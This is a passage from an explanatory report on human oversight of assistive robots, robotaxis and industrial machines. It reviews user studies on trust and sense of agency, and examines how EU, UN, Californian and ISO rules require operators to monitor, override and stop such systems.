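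Chaubey and colleagues found that people felt safer with a controller that was in fact safer. Their controller changes a command only when it would lead to a collision or break another limit. Sixty-six people steered a simulated robot through a maze to a series of goals, once with the controller and once without, and half of them used the controller first. Each session began with two minutes of practice and ended with a survey on a five-point scale.

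With the controller, people reported a lower workload and felt more in control, even though the software could override them. They also finished faster and never collided. The time comparison was fairly strict, because the unassisted times came only from collision-free driving and so excluded delays from crashes.

The evidence on trust is thinner. It rests on agreement with one statement, "I felt safe avoiding obstacles", which doesn't show whether people would trust the controller with anything else. One participant said they took shorter and more aggressive routes with its help. That was sensible in a simulated maze where the controller knew the position of every wall. The same habit would be dangerous near a glass door missing from the robot's map, because the guarantee wouldn't hold there and the person would no longer be leaving a safety margin.

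People may also have come to depend on the help. Those who used the controller first were slower when they later drove without it than people who had started without it, despite more practice in the maze. Chaubey and colleagues describe this as potential reliance. Another explanation is that those drivers became more careful because they had just lost a tool, which would be reasonable.

### People who would rather steer

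Some people keep control even when giving it up would improve the result. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much an assistive arm helped them. The arm used confidence-based blending like Dragan and Srinivasa's. Between tasks, participants could ask for "more", "less", "a little more" or "a little less" help.

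An experimenter turned each request into changes in three settings: the confidence at which the arm began to help, the confidence at which its help peaked, and the maximum amount of help. The steps started at 0.1 and halved whenever someone switched from asking for more help to asking for less, or the reverse. All 17 people found settings they were happy with. Some chose to keep more control even though they performed worse.

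Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied how a robot's share of control affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm towards objects while the experimenters set the robot's share of control to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% without telling them which. As the robot's share rose, performance improved but the sense of agency fell.

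The feeling of agency fell even though the robot took over only the arm's direction, and the person still decided whether it moved and, except very close to the object, how fast. One theory holds that this feeling weakens when an outcome differs noticeably from what the person expected, so Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. A robot could calculate this angle continuously and reduce its help when the angle grew too large, although they propose it only as a stand-in for one part of the feeling.

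They also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks, either controlling it manually or letting it work alone. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

The case study in SAPS involved a 40-year-old man paralysed by a spinal cord injury 20 years earlier. Zhou and colleagues had him control a robot arm directly and with three methods that blended his commands with a VLA's, without telling him which was active. In simulation, blending raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his time by 16.9%. On the real arm, his success rate stayed the same and his time fell by 15.5%. He ranked direct control first both in simulation and on the real arm.

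On the real arm, he also rated direct control as less work than any of the blended methods, so he had a good reason to prefer it besides wanting control. The simulation is better evidence that he wanted control itself, because there he ranked direct control first even though he rated two of the blended methods as less work.

His experience probably mattered more than his injury, since he had used robot arms in many studies but had no training with the blended methods. None of 13 able-bodied people who used the real arm ranked direct control first. They succeeded in only 34.5% of attempts with it, compared with 64 to 77% with blending, so they had less reason to value control.

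Surveys of people with disabilities suggest that many want help as well as control. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited movement in their arms rated their preferred level of automation from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because participants valued their independence from technical devices. In the interviews and home visits in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people wanted to be in control at all times and were wary of how fully autonomous robots might fail. Jonnavittula and colleagues cite surveys in which disabled adults preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control.

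A preference for steering is a poor measure of distrust, because someone may expect the robot to pour their drink well and still want to pour it themselves. Designers can mistake this preference for distrust and try to reassure the person, when an adjustable level of help would suit them better. Most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level, according to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, so researchers often can't tell which level people would choose.

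### Showing the robot's guess and its confidence

A person can judge a robot's reliability better if they can see what it is trying to do. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot arm that infers which object the person wants and helps them reach it. The study kept the controller the same and varied only the information it gave the person.

| | Sparse | Rich |
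|---|---|---|
| Visual | A box around the object the robot thinks the person wants | Boxes around all the candidates, with names and confidence scores |
| Auditory | The object's name, whenever the guess changes | The names of likely objects, with confidence scores |

Twenty-five people tried these four versions, as well as the same assistance without feedback and plain joystick control. In one task, they put bottles and condiments on shelves. In the other, they picked three items from a cluttered group of six and dropped them into recycling bins. After each version, they rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

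All four kinds of feedback helped people work with the robot. Its guess matched the person's real goal more of the time and changed less often, with no significant differences between the four. But trust rose significantly only with the single box in the recycling task, where the average rating went from 4.56 without feedback to 5.52. The single box also produced the largest rise in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, but this was not significant. The two rises are so similar that the difference between the tasks may be due to chance.

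The extra trust may have been deserved even though the software hadn't changed. A person who sees a box around the wrong bottle can steer more clearly towards the right one, which improves the robot's next guess. But the other three kinds of feedback improved the guesses about as much without a clear rise in trust, so better guesses alone don't explain the higher trust.

Participants' preferences followed yet another pattern and varied by task. In the shelving task, 52% chose the rich visual display as their favourite and 24% chose the single box. In the recycling task, 48% chose the single box and 16% the rich display. One participant liked seeing the confidence numbers while shelving but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while recycling. Spoken confidence scores were unpopular in both tasks, and one participant was too distracted by them to concentrate.

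These results suggest that stating a robot's confidence does not reliably raise trust. That isn't necessarily bad, because people should trust a robot less when it reports being only 60% sure. Belsare and colleagues measured trust once after each version, so their ratings can't show whether trust fell when the robot was unsure and rose when it was confident.

The confidence numbers also have to be accurate. If a robot displays 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a person who believes the number will expect 10 mistakes in 100 guesses and get 30. The paper doesn't report how often the robot was right at each level of confidence, so a participant who ignored the numbers may have been no worse off.

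### What an alarm should do to trust

An alarm also signals uncertainty, and we can calculate how much it should change a person's trust in the robot. For example, the earlier detector, which has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, might monitor a robot that fails once in 100 runs.

| | Chance that the run fails |
|---|---|
| Before the run | 1% |
| After an alarm | 15% |
| If no alarm sounds by the end | 0.1% |

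An operator with calibrated trust would check the robot after an alarm while still expecting it to succeed about 85% of the time. They would also trust it more when the detector stayed silent, because nine out of ten failures set off the alarm. That extra trust is justified only while the detector keeps catching failures at that rate. If a new task reduced the rate to 50%, the chance of failure without an alarm would rise fivefold to about 0.5%, and the operator would see no difference on the screen.

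People don't naturally follow this arithmetic, as the earlier experiments on false and missing alarms showed.

None of the four user studies made a robot fail with a warning in some runs and without one in others, so none directly tested whether a warning before a failure preserves trust. The Assistron study comes closest, because Assistron asks for help before a grasp, whereas the VLA alone attempted the grasp without asking. People gave the VLA alone the lowest ratings and found it the most frustrating, but it also completed only 13.7% of the subtasks, so its low ratings are weak evidence that the missing requests for help mattered.

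A better test would keep the robot's failures the same and change only the warnings. For example, two groups might supervise an arm that drops one cup in five, with only one group getting a warning before most of the drops. The researchers would record how often people in each group reached for the controls in failing runs and in good ones. If the warnings improved trust calibration, the warned group would step in more often before a drop and less often when nothing was wrong. Trust ratings alone couldn't show this, since both groups might give the robot the same average score.

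There is some reason to expect a failure to damage trust less if the robot signals beforehand that it is unsure. A failure without warning shows that the robot's confidence can be wrong, so people should trust it less even when it reports high confidence. A failure after a warning gives them no such reason to doubt its confident runs.

### Operators, riders and bystanders

Participants in all four studies steered the robot. They could feel it resist a command, see it head for the wrong object and compare its help with steering by hand. Riders and bystanders don't have this information, so the findings may not apply to them.

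A robotaxi rider can judge whether the car brakes smoothly and takes a sensible route, but can learn almost nothing from riding about how often it crashes. Suppose someone takes 100 rides of five miles each. The chance of a police-reportable crash during those 500 miles is about one in 1,500 at the rate for driverless Waymo cars in the study by Teoh and colleagues, and about one in 500 at the rate the study implies for human drivers. The rider will almost certainly see no crash at either rate, and so can't tell from 100 good rides whether the car is safer than a human driver. Riders have to rely on published crash rates or the company's assurances.

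The Trajectron results suggest that riders may instead judge safety by how predictable the car feels. They could distrust a safe car because it hesitates and changes direction, or trust a car with a serious weakness because it drives smoothly. A screen showing what the car has detected might help, but a rider with no controls can respond only by asking the car to stop or by not riding again.

Bystanders have even less information about the robot, and they never agreed to rely on it. Someone crossing in front of a driverless car can't make eye contact with a driver, so they mostly have to judge by whether the car is slowing down. A wrong guess about the software does them little harm if they wait until the car stops, but if they step out because such cars have always stopped before, they depend on the car detecting them this time.

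Bystanders also learn about different failures than riders do. During the San Francisco blackout, a firefighter stuck behind a stalled Waymo had good reason to distrust the cars in an emergency, whatever their crash rate. A passenger who got home safely the day before had equally good reason to be satisfied. A single survey question about trust in robotaxis would mix the firefighter's judgment of whether the cars get out of the way with the passenger's judgment of the ride.

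## What do laws and standards require?

Riders and bystanders can't judge a robot's safety from their own experience, so they depend on rules that someone else enforces. A rule can require a feature (for example, a stop button), a process (operator training), or a result (operators stopping the robot in time in nine out of ten staged failures). Features are the easiest to inspect, but a stop button helps only if someone presses it in time.

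At the end of 2026, the main new European duties on overseeing robots are law but don't yet apply.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, the oversight rule as officially published online by the European Commission, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to do the following:

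| What overseers must be able to do | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the policy rarely recovers from a missed grasp |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Check the camera even when no alarm has sounded |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a risk score of 0.8 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or override it | Do the task by hand |
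| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press a stop button that doesn't make the arm drop its load |

The stop button is a feature of the system, while an overseer's knowledge of the system's limits depends mostly on a process such as training. The word "effectively" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act suggests that oversight must achieve a result, but the article sets no response time, detection rate or false-alarm rate. It mentions detecting anomalies but doesn't require a failure detector, so a provider could leave detection to a person watching a screen, whose attention may fade within half an hour.

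The requirement on over-reliance is the hardest to enforce. An operator can know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and still stop checking a robot that has worked well for weeks. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a warehouse, for example, the deployer decides how long each shift lasts and how many robots each person supervises.

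Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate duty to teach staff about AI became weaker in 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No such rule covers robots, but a similar one for remote assistance would have required a second agent to answer the question about the school bus in Austin.

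### Which robots the AI Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, a robot's AI can count as high-risk only through one of two routes. The first is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes remote biometric identification. The second, which matters more for robots, covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess that product.

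The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed both the timetable and the scope. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a briefing from the law firm A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

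The Omnibus also clarifies that AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company that sells the stalled-gripper detector to save time on failed runs could argue that the detector only improves performance. But if people working next to the arm rely on the same detector to stop the arm before it hits them, a missed alarm endangers them and the exemption no longer applies.

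Article 14's oversight rule may not apply directly, even to a high-risk robot. The Act divides product safety laws into two groups, and the rule binds only products covered by the first. For the second group, lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into each product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second.

| Robot | Main EU product law | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
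|---|---|---|
| Assistive arm that a company sells as a medical device | Medical devices | Yes, from August 2028, if the AI is high-risk |
| Factory arm or warehouse robot | Machinery | No, but similar rules must apply by August 2028 |
| Car or robotaxi | Vehicle approval | No, vehicle law has to take up the requirements |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, says that manufacturers won't, in principle, need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law. The Commission still has to add requirements to machinery law that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight. Until it publishes them, manufacturers can't know exactly how they will differ from Article 14 of the AI Act.

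Many learned robot arms may fall outside the high-risk class. The main machinery law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lists the machines that need special assessment, including machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. If a VLA moves an arm but a conventional circuit handles every safety stop, the manufacturer can argue that the VLA performs no safety function. People could also disagree about whether a network that stops changing after training is "self-evolving". The general safety requirements for machinery would still apply to the arm.

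The AI Act also largely exempts products already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. If the maker of an assistive arm retrains its policy every few months, whether Article 14 ever applies to that arm could depend on whether regulators count a retrained network as a significant change.

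### Machines that work without a driver

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for robots that move around by themselves, such as pallet carriers. It calls them autonomous mobile machinery if they can perform all their essential safety functions in their working area without constant operator involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give limited orders.

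Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They may do so only when they can see the areas where it moves and works, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. This is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving, so a supervisor can't use the function to steer a pallet robot through a crowded aisle. The regulation separately allows machines that a driver controls remotely, but they must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the machine doesn't receive a validation signal within a specified time.

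The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This prevents robots from working unwatched, but a network failure could then stop every robot in a warehouse at once. The clause sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

The regulation requires that the information give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need their intervention. Read literally, this requires a detection rate of 100% and a warning before any harm occurs. None of the learned detectors described earlier comes close to this on new tasks. Where current technology can't meet an objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer to get as close as possible. It doesn't set a maximum false-alarm rate, so a manufacturer could raise the detection rate by sending so many alerts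 that the supervisor stops responding to them.

Other provisions of the Machinery Regulation reduce reliance on the supervisor. The manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. To reduce fatigue and stress, it must also take account of ergonomic principles, which include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and, where relevant, having an autonomous machine communicate what it is going to do and why. The designer should therefore try to make it unnecessary for an employer to have one person watch a reliable robot all day.

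### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130.

When the car can't continue driving itself, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must make this request more intense within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken control, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the driving system has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

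For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The manoeuvre should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which takes another 163 metres:

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

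The car therefore has to know more than half a kilometre in advance that it will need the driver.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in simulators. By the rough estimate used earlier for slow drivers, about one driver in 600 would take longer, though some of the others would take over badly. The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available, for example by detecting blinking or movement, and to warn a driver who appears unavailable.

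Regulation 157 sets a minimum time that the car must wait for the driver to take over before it stops. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that a given share of ordinary drivers take over safely within that time. Because the car stops if nobody responds, a sleeping driver is less dangerous than in a system that depends on a takeover.

The UN has since regulated other kinds of automation. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, applies to systems that require the driver to keep watching the road, and it requires the car to detect and warn inattentive drivers. UN vehicle regulators also planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in cars without a driver. The draft would require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.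 A safety case could include tests of remote operators if the argument relied on those operators.

### Remote operators in the United States

Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test driverless cars to maintain a two-way communication link between each car and its remote operator. Companies must also train these operators and certify that they hold the right driving licence. In 2025, the department proposed more detailed rules that distinguish people who drive a car remotely from people who only give it guidance.

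A state law, AB 1777, added duties from 1 July 2026. Companies must provide a dedicated phone line for emergency services and a way to talk to someone through the car. When officials send an emergency message about an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The law was passed in 2024, before the San Francisco blackout, but it addresses part of what went wrong there. The deadline applies only to giving the order, so a company could meet it while a stalled car still blocked an ambulance.

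Federal rules cover the operator in much less detail. The national road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but these reports don't show how often remote staff prevented a crash or gave a wrong answer. Senator Markey sought to fill this gap, and his inquiry produced some of the best public information on remote assistance. But the companies didn't have to answer his letter, so they could withhold how often their cars request help.

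### Factory arms and humanoids

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Such standards are usually voluntary, but following one that the EU has officially listed makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law.

ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger. It also separates automatic operation from manual modes. In the usual manual mode, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second while someone works close to it. The person holds an enabling switch with three positions, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle one. If the person is frightened and lets go or squeezes hard, the robot stops. The switch avoids most of the delays that slow a takeover because the person doesn't have to recognise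 a failure and choose a response.

When someone controls the robot from a handheld panel, commands from elsewhere must not be able to start it moving. This prevents a remote operator from restarting an arm while a technician is reaching into the workspace. The rule also suits traded control, where confusion over who is in control can be dangerous.

The standard also requires data on how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels in that time. These measurements start at the stop signal, so they would be the same even if a failure detector sent that signal two seconds late.

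Safety engineers require stop circuits to be much more reliable than a learned detector can be. A common requirement for robot safety functions, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If an arm does 60 runs an hour, 1% of them fail, and a detector misses 12% of the failures, the detector would miss about one failure every 14 hours. Most of those would only be dropped blocks, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but the gap explains why an engineer would normally add a learned detector to the conventional safety circuit instead of replacing the circuit with it.

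Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely than fixed arms. A fixed arm with brakes can usually lose power safely, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over if the power is cut. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must actively balance. For these robots, a safe stop may mean kneeling or sitting down under power, which takes time and requires the controller to keep working.

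### Testing the detector and operator together

None of these rules clearly requires a manufacturer to prove that its failure detector and its operators can catch failures together.

| Rule | Feature | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Override and safe stop | Awareness of limits and over-reliance | "Effective" oversight, with no number |
| Machinery Regulation | Remote stop and alerts | Risk assessment | Alerts to dangerous situations, with no number |
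| UN Regulation 157 | Driver monitoring and warnings | Safety audit of the manufacturer | At least ten seconds before the car begins to stop |
| California | Two-way link and emergency phone line | Operator training | Two minutes to redirect a fleet |
| ISO 10218 | Stops, modes and enabling switch | Risk assessment | Measured stopping time and distance |

A system can pass separate checks of its parts and still fail as a whole. In a hypothetical system, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of failures, 60% of those alarms come early enough to help, and the operator responds correctly to 90% of the early alarms. The system then prevents only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%, of failures.

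The AI Act comes closest to requiring a combined test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and a regulator could reasonably expect those tests to include the operator. The Omnibus also lets EU countries allow real-world tests of whether high-risk AI in machinery and vehicles meets the Act's requirements. These include human oversight, so a manufacturer could use such a test to stage harmless failures in front of its real operators.

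The trial needn't be large. If operators caught all of 29 independent staged failures, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of similar ones, because a team with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

The staged failures would have to resemble real ones and come without warning during normal work. Otherwise people would do better in the test than with real failures, as they probably do in driving simulators where they expect to take over.

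### Whether oversight duties help or mislead

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules on human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't make the corrections the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed tools look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the tool. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence, before using a tool, that people can oversee it effectively, and that the public should be able to review this evidence.

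In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, an expert similarly warns that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* goes further and claims there is no evidence that oversight works. That claim is too strong for robots, since the Lunar Lander experiment showed that a person can help a learned controller succeed, but there is much less evidence that a person reduces harm.

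Green's argument may also apply less strongly to robots than to the government tools he studied. An official who overrides a risk score may never learn whether the override was right, whereas someone who stops a robot arm can often see within seconds what it was about to hit. A stop button can work even if the person pressing it doesn't understand the robot's policy. His argument is stronger for remote assistance, where an agent has to judge an unfamiliar scene from camera images and may never see the consequences of their answer.

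In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest an accident to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame because she had broken Uber's rules, but the car had alerted her too late to act, and Uber's oversight was weak.

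Defenders of oversight duties accept much of this and argue for better conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions. The person needs the power to change what happens, enough information to understand the situation, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. The Austin agent had the power to send the car on, but evidently didn't understand what the bus was doing. These conditions can guide decisions about blame as well as design, because an operator who never had the time or information to act can't fairly be held responsible.

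The text of Article 14 also partly supports the defenders. It presents oversight as protection particularly against risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, and it makes the provider responsible for enabling people to oversee the system. A provider whose alarms regularly came too late would struggle to claim that it had enabled oversight. Green's objection still has force as long as nobody is required to measure whether alarms come in time.

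Liability law can spare the operator some of the cost. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to bring into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. If a defect and an operator's mistake together injure a bystander, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The operator may still face a separate claim or a criminal charge.

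Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses criminal blame more directly. Once the system is in force, the person in the driving seat will be immune from most offences that arise from how an authorised car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the person hasn't taken over by the end of the transition period. How fair this is depends on whether the period gives an ordinary person who has been reading or watching a film enough time to take over, which regulators could test.
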